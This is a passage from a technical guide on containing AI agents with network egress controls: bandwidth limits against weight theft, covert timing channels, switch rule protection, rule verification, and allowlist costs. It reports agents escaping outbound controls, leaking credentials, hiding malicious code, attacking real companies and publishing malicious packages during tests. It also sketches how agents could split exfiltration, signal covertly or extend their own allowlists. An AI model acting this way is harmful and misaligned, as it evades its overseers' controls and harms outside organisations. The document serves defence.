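| 70 billion one-byte weights | 70 gigabytes | 16 hours | 6.5 days | 3.5 years |
| Weights of a larger model | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 93 days | 51 years |

A volume limit therefore protects large assets, especially those that are of little use when incomplete. Half of a model's weights are probably worth much less than half as much as the full set. In a customer database, however, each record is useful to a thief on its own. With a 1 Mb/s limit, a thief could still copy a 10-gigabyte database in less than a day and would have the first records almost immediately.

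A limit on data volume does not protect short secrets. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, an agent found 14 credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the agents' message board. At 40 bytes each, all 14 would fit into one packet. Ideas can be short too. RAND, an American research institute, notes in a report on protecting AI companies' algorithmic insights that such insights can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations.

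Harmful requests are often just as short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix. The agent used a second account to make the change look approved. The whole attempt could have taken far less data than an ordinary day's work.

### Many agents and long runs

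If the operator gives each of n agents its own policer, the bound for all of them together is

n(b + rT)

A hundred agents limited to 1 Mb/s each can together send out 1.08 terabytes a day, so if they divide the terabyte of weights among themselves, they can send all of it in about 22 hours. With a single 1 Mb/s policer for the whole group, the same transfer takes 93 days. The limit therefore has to cover the agents' total traffic, particularly since agents at OpenAI have shared files and instructions without anyone planning for it.

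In the example network, rule P3 is a good place for this policer because it covers all web traffic from the agents to the outside, which goes from the proxy to the model provider. Rule P2 also needs a limit, since the proxy's name lookups can carry data out. If the operator attaches a separate policer to each rule, the total limit is the sum of their limits. If a switch has several forwarding chips and each keeps its own bucket, a single configured limit may let through several times the intended rate.

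When agents share a policer, one agent can use up the allowance and slow down the others. They can notice this, so agents could use the slowdown to signal each other. A second, lower limit for each agent reduces both problems.

The total data that can leave under a rate limit also grows with time. At 1 Mb/s, an agent that runs for 30 days can send 324 gigabytes. To cap the total, the operator needs a quota, enforced by a program that reads the rule's counter and adds a deny rule when the total reaches, say, 5 gigabytes. Some extra data can leave between readings. With one reading a minute and a 10 Mb/s policer, the excess is at most 75 megabytes plus the burst. Without a policer, a 400-gigabit link could carry 3 terabytes in that minute.

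The quota also has to count data sent in earlier runs. If it resets with each run, an agent can leave a note of how far it got, and the agent in the next run can continue sending from there.

### Bandwidth limits for model weights

Model weights, unlike most secrets, are not small compared with a company's normal traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that their size makes weights unlike emails or source code. A tight cap on the data leaving the servers that run a model might stop an attacker in full control of those servers from getting the weights out, while still letting customers receive their answers. Upload limits are also fairly simple to enforce compared with other defences against skilled attackers.

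How well a volume limit works depends on how much data has to leave anyway. Suppose a data centre sends its customers 200 gigabytes of text a day and has a daily limit of 800 gigabytes to allow for busy periods. An attacker could use the spare 600 gigabytes to steal a terabyte of weights in 1.7 days without affecting any customer. With a limit of 250 gigabytes, only 50 would be spare and the theft would take 20 days. The attacker could go faster by crowding out customers' answers, but then customers would complain.

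*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses very well and model weights generally do not, so a defender who compresses all answers can lower the limit on data volume without hurting customers much. For the most capable models, it also proposes that the model only answer questions, with a strict limit on the number of bits in each answer, and that a less capable model use these answers to write the full text.

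An attacker might still hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends combining limits on all outbound channels with checks on the answers. It also suggests letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't send data unprompted.

Anthropic has used such limits since at least May 2025, when it described "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold its weights. It called these controls experimental, while many of the more than 100 new security controls they were part of followed established practice. It expected rates to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. Introducing the controls had already required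 it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the controls more modestly, as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. In August, its list of ten controls still included them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without indicating which six. None of these accounts gives a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

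RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels and lists a stronger form of the control, "hardware-enforced limits on output rate", at the fourth, which should withstand most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups. Anthropic's programme explicitly excludes state attackers who target the company with new methods. A hardware limit matters more against such attackers because they are more likely to take over the software that would otherwise enforce it. For the fifth level, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built centres with data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. RAND recommends these centres mainly for national security and emergency response, since they restrict connections and physical access too much for general use.

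Anthropic is also moving towards isolation. In 2025 it thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to other networks. By May 2026, it doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. It then built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and in October it announced plans to run models in isolated environments soon. It has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Even an isolated model has to deliver its answers, so there is still an outbound channel to limit.

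After the July incident, OpenAI included "volumetric detection" on approved network connections in its plan of action. The plan gives no thresholds and doesn't specify whether unusual volumes trigger only an alert or also a block. An agent can avoid an alert with a fixed threshold by staying below it. If the threshold is 5 gigabytes a day, an agent that sends 4.9 gigabytes a day can move a terabyte in about 204 days, unless somebody also checks the total over several months.

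A rate limit gives defenders more time to detect a leak, so it has to be low enough for the time detection takes. At OpenAI, an agent got past the outbound controls on the night of 9 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI reports no theft of weights, but ten days would have been just long enough to send a terabyte at 10 Mb/s. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning in a model's reasoning. At 10 Mb/s, at most 2.25 gigabytes can leave in that time.

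### Information in timing and packet sizes

The token-bucket bound covers only the bits inside packets. A packet's departure time and length can also carry information to somebody watching the link, which makes them a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

Their capacity has a simple upper bound. Suppose that an observer can tell apart at most N combinations of length and timing for each packet. Each packet's pattern can then carry at most log2 N bits, and if the agent sends at most k packets per second, the channel carries at most

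k × log2 N bits per second

At 10 packets per second, with 16 distinguishable combinations (4 bits) per packet, an agent could send out 10 × 4 = 40 bits per second. A 256-bit key could leave in 6.4 seconds, while a terabyte would take more than 6,000 years. Random network delays usually lower the real capacity below this figure.

A policer reduces k. The shortest Ethernet frame has 512 bits, so a 1 Mb/s limit permits about 1,950 such frames per second once the burst allowance is used up. At 4 bits per frame, their patterns could carry 7.8 kb/s, less than 1 percent of the permitted rate.

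A switch forwards packets without changing their length, so another device has to make them more alike to reduce N. The proxy could pad all packets to the same size and send them at fixed intervals, with dummy packets when there is nothing to send. If every packet looked the same and left on schedule, N would be 1 and log2 N would be 0. However, this wastes bandwidth and delays urgent requests. Allowing a few sizes and slightly irregular intervals reduces both problems, but leaves a small, known capacity for signalling through packet size and timing.

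MIRI argues for such a compromise in a different setting, where inspectors need to isolate a data centre they don't trust. Accepting a few kilobits per second of leakage could make the defences vastly cheaper, and that rate would still be far too slow to move large models. But at 5 kb/s a 40-byte key can leak in 64 milliseconds, so a relay that keeps keys off the agent's machine protects them better than any rate limit.

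## What keeps the rules correct and out of the agent's reach?

A switch applies its rules in hardware, but software writes them. An operator, or a program acting for one, sends a rule list to the switch over a management connection. The switch's operating system translates the list into values and masks and writes them into the TCAM, which applies whatever entries it holds. An agent that could change those entries would not need to find gaps in them. Authorised staff can also open a gap by mistake, which is how Claude models reached the internet in four incidents in 2026.

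### Where the filter sits

Suppose that an agent runs in a virtual machine on a server, and that a cable connects the server to the switch. The operator can filter the agent's packets at four points along the way:

| Place of the filter | Who can change the rules | If the agent controls its virtual machine | If the agent also controls the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system of the virtual machine | Administrators of that machine | Lost | Lost |
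| Hypervisor on the server | Administrators of the server | Holds | Lost |
| Network card | Whoever manages the card | Holds | Holds only if the server cannot reconfigure the card |
| Switch | Network administrators | Holds | Holds unless the agent can log in to the switch |

When an agent at OpenAI gained full control of its virtual machine in July 2026, network controls outside the machine still blocked its connection.

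A filter close to the agent has other advantages. A firewall inside the virtual machine can identify which program sent a packet. A hypervisor can identify which virtual machine sent it, and can block traffic between two machines on the same server, which may never reach the switch. The switch receives the traffic of all the server's virtual machines over one cable. If the server runs ten agents with different allowlists, an agent that has taken over the server can use all ten addresses, so the switch can only limit it to destinations on any of the ten lists. Some cloud networks also wrap each virtual machine's packets in outer packets addressed from server to server, and a switch that reads only the outer header cannot check the inner addresses. An operator can use both kinds of filter, with precise rules in the hypervisor and a coarser list on the switch in case the hypervisor fails.

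Claude Cowork also combines inner and outer layers. Anthropic deliberately kept the four isolation mechanisms inside the guest system minimal and left the rest of the isolation to the two outside it. Security software on the user's computer cannot inspect what happens inside the virtual machine, which appears as a single process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but cannot use them for live monitoring. A switch outside the computer could still record the headers of all outgoing traffic.

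Who can grant exceptions also matters. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to run a command without protection. The first version of Cowork had no component that could grant an exception. A company can recreate the problem around a switch if it automates requests for new rules, because an agent that can file requests nobody examines can extend its own allowlist.

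The agent must not be able to write the filter's settings either. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, Claude Code read a settings file from a project folder at startup and ran a command that an attacker had put in it, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed the program to read such files only after the user has agreed. A firewall that loads its rules from a folder shared with the agent would have a similar weakness.

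### Protecting the management plane

The management plane includes the switch's login service, its web and programming interfaces, its console socket, and any server that stores and distributes configurations. An arrow in the reach graph from the agent to any of these would be especially dangerous, because the agent could use it to add any other arrow.

Suppose the switch in the example network has the management address 10.1.99.2, on a network used only for management. The agents cannot reach it because no rule permits that address. But the switch also acts as the agents' router, so it has an address in their subnet, 10.1.20.1. Rule 4 covers that address too, but the operator should still turn off logins there so that a mistake in the list cannot give the agents a way to change it.

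The machines that the agents may contact need similar limits. Rules P4 and M3 stop the proxy and the package mirror from opening connections to the management network. The name server has no port list yet, so an agent that took it over could try to log in to the switch from there.

Security agencies in the United States and allied countries have repeatedly warned of intruders who take over routers, switches and firewalls. They often get in through unpatched flaws, weak or stolen passwords, or management interfaces left open to the internet. Some have then changed the device's access lists to admit their own addresses. The agencies commonly recommend a separate management network, personal accounts with a second login factor, prompt updates, and regular comparison of the current configuration with an approved copy. This advice applies here because an agent skilled at hacking could try to get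 in the same ways.

*Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud lets only trusted services connect to the management interfaces of its network devices. The addresses of these interfaces change as the network grows, so a program keeps checking that the rules still protect them.

The separation is harder to maintain when the agent's job is to manage infrastructure. Podala Narasimha's proposed design for such agents on Kubernetes assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The agent has no network route to the server that stores the cluster's configuration, including its network policies. It can only ask tool servers, which hold the necessary credentials, to act. Where possible, the agent proposes a change for review instead of making it directly. A sample rule also blocks certain changes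 by agent accounts, even if an agent reaches the configuration server with a stolen credential. But the rule covers only deployments and similar workloads, so the operator needs to restrict changes to network policies separately. Podala Narasimha has not tested the design experimentally.

Programs that update the rules automatically also belong to the management plane. The periodic refresh described earlier turns DNS answers into permit rules, so whoever controls a permitted name's DNS records can add addresses to the allowlist. The operator can limit the damage by letting the program change only the destination address of certain rules, and only to addresses within the provider's published range.

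For other changes, a second person can review the new list before it takes effect, with help from software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they merge. If an agent wrote the change, the reviewer should not be another agent that can read the first agent's messages, because the first agent could try to persuade it.

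### Updates, restarts and failures

If a switch deletes its old access list before loading an updated one, packets pass unfiltered in between, and a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry 5 gigabytes in a tenth of a second. It is safer to load the new list alongside the old one and then change over in a single step.

This needs room for both lists. The allowlists for a hundred agents described earlier take 10,100 entries, so two copies need 20,200, but one slice of the largest Nexus chip holds 13,568. If both copies don't fit, the operator can shut down the agents' ports during the update.

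A stateless switch applies a new rule to every later packet, including packets of connections that are already open. A stateful firewall may keep admitting those connections until somebody clears its connection table, so an operator who removes a permitted destination during an incident should clear the table as well.

Many switches keep the running configuration separate from the one they load at startup. If an operator adds an urgent deny rule but forgets to save it, the rule is lost when the switch restarts. The agents' ports should also stay off until the switch has loaded its access lists.

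A switch that loses power forwards nothing, so the failure stops the agents' work without letting their traffic out. Some other filtering devices have a bypass that connects their two sides when they fail, and traffic then flows unfiltered. The same happens if the agents' server has a second cable to a backup switch without the access list, because their traffic moves to that switch when the first one fails.

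### How often operators make mistakes

Protecting the management plane does not stop authorised staff from writing the wrong rules. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined 84 sets of firewall rules collected from companies between 2003 and 2005. Wool did not know what each company wanted to permit, so he looked for 36 errors that break widely accepted practice.

The firewalls often put almost no limits on outgoing traffic. More than 80 percent let over 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, and more than 60 percent let file-sharing traffic out. More than 60 percent also had at least one rule that permitted every service to every destination. If such a rule covered an agent's address, the agent could reach the whole internet.

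An error can be as small as a missing port number. On the Cisco firewalls in the study, a rule without one applied to all ports. If an operator forgot the "443" in rule 2 of the example list, the agents could reach all 65,536 TCP ports on the package mirror. Package downloads would still work, so nobody would have a reason to look at the rule.

More complex configurations had more kinds of error. Wool fitted this formula to the data:

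number of error types ≈ 8 × log10(C) − 10

For a Cisco firewall, complexity is the number of lines in its configuration minus 50. A complexity of 100 corresponds to about 6 types of error, and 1,000 to about 14. Newer versions of the firewall software did not have noticeably fewer errors. Wool therefore recommends giving a new subnet its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. By the same reasoning, agents should have their own subnet with its own short access list.

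The companies in the study had bought software to analyse their rules, some probably because they had trouble managing them, so their rules may be worse than average. The data is also more than 20 years old. But an earlier study by Wool, of 37 rule sets from 2001, found the same link between complexity and errors.

### Checking a rule list exhaustively

An operator can test a list by sending packets, but can't test every possible header. The five fields total 104 bits, which gives about 2 × 10^31 combinations. Sending each one once over a 400-gigabit link would take about 10^15 years.

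A program can check them all by calculating with sets of headers. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, treat a header as a string of bits without any particular meaning. As in a TCAM, a pattern of 0s, 1s and x's stands for all the headers that match it. The program needs three operations:

- **Intersection** finds the headers that match both of two patterns. If one pattern has a 0 where the other has a 1, there are none. Otherwise, the result has an x only where both patterns do.
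- **Complement** finds the headers that do not match a pattern. It produces one new pattern for each specified bit, with that bit reversed and x's everywhere else.
- **Difference**, written A − B, is the intersection of A with the complement of B. If it is empty, every header in A is also in B.

Suppose that the company sets up more package servers in the block 10.1.6.0/26, which runs from 10.1.6.0 to 10.1.6.63. The block also contains a backup server, 10.1.6.40, that the agents must not reach. An operator writes:

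- E1. Permit TCP from 10.1.20.0/24, any port, to 10.1.6.0/26, port 443.
- E2. Deny TCP from 10.1.20.0/24, any port, to 10.1.6.40, port 443.
- E3. Deny everything.

E1 and E2 differ only in the last byte of the destination address, which is 00xxxxxx in E1 and 00101000 in E2. A packet reaches E2 only if it does not match E1. The complement of 00xxxxxx consists of two patterns, 1xxxxxxx and x1xxxxxx. Neither includes 00101000, which starts with two 0s. The difference E2 − E1 is therefore empty, so no packet will ever match E2.

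The program then compares the permitted set P with the intended set I. P contains all 64 addresses in the block, and I contains 63 of them. The comparison gives

P − I = 00101000, or 10.1.6.40

I − P = empty

The list wrongly permits the backup server but doesn't block anything it should permit. If the operator moves E2 above E1, the list permits exactly what it should.

Several earlier rules can also together make a later one useless. Suppose one rule permits the lower half of the block, another permits the upper half, and a third denies the whole block. The two permits cover the deny only in combination, so a program that compares rules only in pairs would miss the problem. Batfish, a tool for analysing network configurations, has a query that finds such rules and identifies the earlier lines responsible, as described in its *Access-lists and firewall rules*. Its guide to *Safely refactoring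 ACLs and firewall rules* uses the query to remove two useless lines from a long example list.

A list can be wrong even if every rule has some effect, such as when a permit rule's mask is too wide. Comparing P with I also catches this, but only if someone specifies I separately. If the operator copies I from the rule list, both sets will contain the same mistakes.

### Rule lists as logical formulas

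Jayaraman and Bjørner developed a tool called SecGuru that checks Azure's rule lists with a theorem prover. Microsoft used it to replace manual reviews of access-list updates. Let r_i mean that a packet matches rule i, and P_i that the part of the list from rule i onwards permits the packet. Then:

P_i = r_i OR P_(i+1), if rule i is a permit

P_i = (NOT r_i) AND P_(i+1), if rule i is a deny

After the last rule, P is false, which represents the default deny. For E1 and E2, this gives

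P = r_1 OR ((NOT r_2) AND false) = r_1

The deny rule has disappeared from the formula, which confirms that the rule has no effect. To compare the list with the intended set, the prover looks for a header that satisfies "P AND NOT I". If no such header exists, the list permits nothing beyond what the operator intended.

Azure's hypervisor filters follow a different convention, in which any matching deny overrides every permit. With the final deny left implicit, the same two rules then mean

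P = r_1 AND (NOT r_2)

and the backup server is blocked. An operator who copied a correct list from a hypervisor to a switch could therefore open a path without changing a single rule.

SecGuru also compares two versions of a list and shows which packets only one of them permits. In one example, a list admits TCP packets from a single address block, and somebody adds a rule that admits "established" traffic from anywhere. The comparison shows that the new list admits all other valid TCP packets except those that open a connection.

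The tool helped Microsoft clean up an old list of more than 3,000 rules at the border between Azure and the internet. The list had grown for years without a plan, and changes to it had often caused outages. Staff wrote down the traffic they knew the list had to permit or deny and checked every change against these requirements. They cut the list to under 1,000 rules without a major outage. Jayaraman and colleagues also found that when rules in use drifted from the approved version, it was often because an administrator had changed them while fixing an urgent problem.

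### From one list to a whole network

A correct list on one switch does not help if packets can leave by another route. To check every route, Kazemian and colleagues model each device as a function that takes the headers arriving at one port and returns the headers that leave at other ports. Their program starts with every header a machine could send and applies the functions along each possible path. If no headers reach the destination, the machine cannot send packets there.

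A check of the route from the student dormitories to the computer science department on Stanford University's backbone showed that the network enforced all the restrictions its administrator had noted in the configuration. Managers elsewhere said they kept old rules because they were afraid to delete them. A tool that runs such checks would let them see the effect of a deletion in advance.

Batfish predicts how a network will behave from its configuration files, so operators can check a change before they make it. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced the tool, reports many violations in the configurations of two large university networks, and the operators confirmed most of them as errors. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who expected to change two devices to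 connect a network to its provider in a new way, but repeated checks showed that ten needed changes.

These checks are fast enough for everyday use:

| Tool | What it checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Header space analysis | Stanford's backbone, with 26 routers and switches and 1,500 access-list rules | 151 seconds to build the model, then 13 seconds per route on average |
| SecGuru | An Azure list of 200 to 1,000 rules, against one requirement | 0.3 seconds on average |
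| Batfish | A data-centre network with 2,735 devices | About 5 minutes, including 100 queries about who can reach a destination |

All three tools check a model of the network, which can differ from the real one. Brown and colleagues found that most differences came from undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to a routing policy that does not exist. They test their model against real device software and compare two of their own analysis programs, but these tests do not guarantee that the model is right. A model based on the written configuration may also fail to show that an access list does not fit into the TCAM. No tool can find a route through a cable or wireless adapter that is missing from its data.

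The network can also change after the check. Brown and colleagues report that changes outside the normal process are common in most networks, so many operators also check the deployed configuration regularly. An agent with access to the switch could still open a path and close it again between two checks without being noticed. *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) extends the earlier method to check changes as they happen. A log of configuration changes on a separate machine would also leave evidence of a brief opening.

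Exhaustive checks are practical here because header filters ignore the payload, so header space analysis leaves it out of its model. For a device that reads the payload, the model would have to include the entire packet, up to about 12,000 bits instead of 104. A proxy that decrypts requests is therefore much harder to check exhaustively than the access list in front of it.

### Anthropic's open path

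In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, which made up three incidents.

The tests asked Claude to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompts that there was no internet access. But the test environments, from an outside partner called Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed.

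In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

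The review had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August and discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other incident of similar severity. The total is therefore seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner.

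The small count of seven runs does not show how many environments were open, because a model that never tries to reach the internet leaves no sign that it could have. About six months passed between the January incident and the discovery of the problem. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It does not discuss switches, but an enforced default-deny list would probably have closed this path. Claude's packets to PyPI and to the companies' websites would have matched only the final deny rule, whatever Claude believed about its surroundings. This assumes that the list covered the test machines and permitted only the connection to the model, and that no permitted service forwarded requests to other destinations.

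It also assumes that somebody had installed the list. People who believed the environment was already closed might have seen no need for one. A default-deny list therefore protects best against this kind of misunderstanding when every new environment gets one automatically and a separate team must approve any exception.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably detected this behaviour. But new monitors that examine a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Claude's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A header filter cannot fail this way because it does not process the model's reasoning.

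Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had already begun hardening its own systems in April, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but this work overlooked the tests, particularly those run by partners. A later search of its internal tests also found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although no system outside them was compromised.

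Anthropic and partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards should now run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

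In the example network, the operator could start a check before each run by making ten connection attempts from the agent's machine to a test server outside the company. The server should receive nothing, and the switch's counter for rule 4 should rise by at least ten. If the server receives nothing but the counter does not rise, something else stopped the packets, and the operator does not know whether the switch would have blocked them. The operator should repeat the test with UDP and IPv6, and also from the proxy and the mirror, which each have their own access list.

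## How does a strict allowlist affect the agent's work?

An agent in the example network can reach only a proxy, a package mirror and a name server. If a job needs something these three do not supply, the agent may fail, spend more time and money, or look for another route.

### An experiment with twelve coding agents

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what security restrictions cost. They tested 12 coding agents, each a pairing of a model with an agent program, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The tasks involve command-line work such as compiling software, training small models and setting up servers. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three policies:

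| Policy | User rights | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Administrator | No added limits | Unrestricted |
| Ordinary user | No administrator rights | No added limits | Unrestricted |
| Strict | No administrator rights, with further limits | Read-only outside a few working folders | 205 permitted domain names |

They adapted the 205 names from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. The list covers code hosts, package registries and cloud platforms, but they added nothing for particular tasks. Under the strict policy, all traffic had to pass through a proxy on the agent's machine, and a firewall rule rejected direct connections. The agent lacked the rights to change the proxy or the firewall rule. If it requested an unlisted name, the proxy returned the web error code 403 ("forbidden") without an explanation. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions.

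All 12 agents' success rates were 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower under the strict policy than under the open one, and their cost per task was 16 to 167 percent higher. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest increase in cost.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
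|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. Most of the additional failures were timeouts, and most of the rest were wrong solutions. Successful runs also used 26 percent more tokens than successful runs of the same agent on the same task under the open policy.

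### How much of the loss comes from the network

The strict policy added several restrictions at once, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the allowlist alone. The table shows that removing administrator rights lowered success by 5.6 points. The allowlist, the read-only folders and the extra limits on user rights together lowered it by another 1.8 points, which limits how large the allowlist's own effect can have been in this setup. Four of the 12 agents scored slightly higher under the strict policy than as ordinary users, probably by chance.

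An allowlist might have a larger effect on an agent that keeps its administrator rights. An ordinary user usually can't install system packages, so blocking the downloads changes little.

Fifty of the benchmark's reference solutions, the worked answers that come with the tasks, still worked under the strict policy. For 32 other tasks, Davidovich and colleagues had to write new solutions that complied with it. By their classification, the network limits alone broke 6 of the 32 original solutions, the other restrictions alone broke 15, and both contributed to breaking the remaining 11. Two of the 6 failed only because the policy blocked downloads of packages they didn't need.

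Six of the seven impossible tasks required the agent to write to a protected folder. The seventh was impossible only because of the network list. The agent had to find the number of tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, and no permitted site had the necessary file.

An operator who judged the restrictions by their refusal counts would overestimate the harm from the network list. In the strict runs with complete logs, 5,250 of the 5,800 blocked actions were network requests, but many of these were repeats. Runs with at least one network refusal had 10.5 on average, and Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of network refusals were for a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Package installers often retry automatically, so a repeat doesn't show that the agent decided to try again.

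In one statistics task, the network allowlist slowed the agents, but the other restrictions led to the failures. In 31 of the task's 36 strict runs, the main download sites for the programming language R returned the 403 error. The agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository. Nearly all of them then computed correct results, but every run failed because the agents had installed the package in private folders where the grading program could not find it.

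The list had little effect partly because it was broad. For example, Davidovich and colleagues solved one task by fetching a Hugging Face model from Amazon's storage service, which the entry *.amazonaws.com permits. They found copies of another model on GitHub. But anyone can rent storage from Amazon, so an agent could also use the Amazon entry to send data to a stranger. About a dozen entries belong to analytics and monitoring services, which exist to receive data from programs. The experiment measured how much the restrictions hindered the agent's work, not how much protection they provided, and a list short enough to block such uploads would probably hinder the work more.

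### Lists for different jobs

An operator can keep lists short by giving each kind of agent access only to what its job requires. The lists in this table would go into a proxy or a name-aware policy, because a switch cannot match names and many of these names resolve to addresses that change or are shared.

| Agents | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Maiti, research and development | api.anthropic.com, api.github.com, api.linear.app |
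| Maiti, operations | api.anthropic.com, hooks.slack.com, api.telegram.org |
| Maiti, security audit | api.anthropic.com, all the machines that run agents, Google Cloud's metadata service |
| Zarov and colleagues, training | Depends on the task, with ready-made rules for Python, npm, Go and Rust packages, Ubuntu software and Hugging Face's file servers |
| Davidovich and colleagues, strict policy | 205 names for software development, plus the agent's own model provider |

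The audit agents' list is short, but it may be the most dangerous of Maiti's three. An attacker who took over an audit agent could try to reach every other agent's machine. The metadata service can also give programs the credentials of the cloud machine they run on, which is why the strict policy in *Permission Denied* always blocks it. The operations list is also weak, because hooks.slack.com accepts messages for any company's Slack workspace, including an attacker's.

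Short lists can easily leave out something necessary. The research and development agents can call GitHub's API, but the usual command for copying a repository contacts github.com, which is not on their list. The 205-name list includes 12 GitHub names. Maiti also writes that the agents use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, but all three lists include Anthropic's own API and nothing from Amazon. Agents that use Bedrock would lose access to their model if an operator enforced these lists as printed.

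Zarov and colleagues write rules for each task, so two agents with the same role can have different access. In their machine-learning tasks, for instance, agents may download Python packages and models but not datasets from Hugging Face.

### How a refusal reaches the agent

When a switch silently drops a packet, the agent's machine can't tell it from a lost one, so it repeats the connection request. Suppose that it waits one second after the first attempt and doubles the wait each time, for seven attempts in all, as Linux did by default for many years. It then reports failure after

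1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 seconds

If an agent met 10.5 refusals in a row and each took 127 seconds, it would lose about 22 minutes. Many programs give up sooner, but some then start again. A proxy can refuse all of those requests in well under a second.

The revised example network avoids most of these waits. The proxy refuses disallowed requests from tools that use it. Other tools have to look up their destination first, and the name server refuses the lookup immediately. Rule 4 silently drops packets only when a tool already has an outside address, such as one written into a script.

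A fast refusal can still mislead an agent. Websites also return code 403 when a visitor lacks permission, so an agent may conclude that the site itself refused the request and try another. This may be why the agents in the statistics task tried so many mirrors. A proxy that decrypts traffic, like the one Zarov and colleagues built, can include the reason for a refusal in an ordinary web response. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic has to refuse before the encrypted connection begins, and many tools then display only the error code.

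The higher task success that Summers and colleagues found suggests that explaining refusals helps, though Davidovich and colleagues did not compare bare refusals with explained ones. In the example network, the proxy could reply that the destination is not permitted, that packages are on the mirror, and that the agent should report anything else it needs. A hostile agent could discover most of this anyway by trying destinations.

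### Building a list from observed traffic

Operators often don't know in advance which destinations an agent needs. *Egress control for AI agents*, a practitioner's guide, recommends running the agent on real tasks while a proxy logs its requests without blocking them, then building an allowlist from the log and enforcing it.

*Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) demonstrates an audit mode in Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and running agents. The example agent processes invoices and needs two services, one for payment records and one for vendors. The operator writes a policy that permits only their host names, but first sets it to "Audit" and observes the agent's calls in a test environment. After switching to "Enforced", the operator tests one permitted call and one that the policy should block. The feature is a preview that Microsoft does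 not intend for production use. Foundry's own required connections stay open under any policy, so the policy restricts only the agent's application traffic.

Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* uses a similar order, with the policies in place before the operator turns on enforcement. Microsoft's *Control egress*, which covers its Azure sandboxes, describes a log of allowed and denied requests that operators can check when a sandbox seems to need another host.

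The main risk is that an operator treats every destination in the log as necessary. The Terminal-Bench reference solutions contact 30 outside domains, 21 of which are not among the 205 permitted names. A list copied from their traffic would include all 21, although only one task requires any of them. For the other tasks, a permitted site offers an equivalent or the download is unnecessary.

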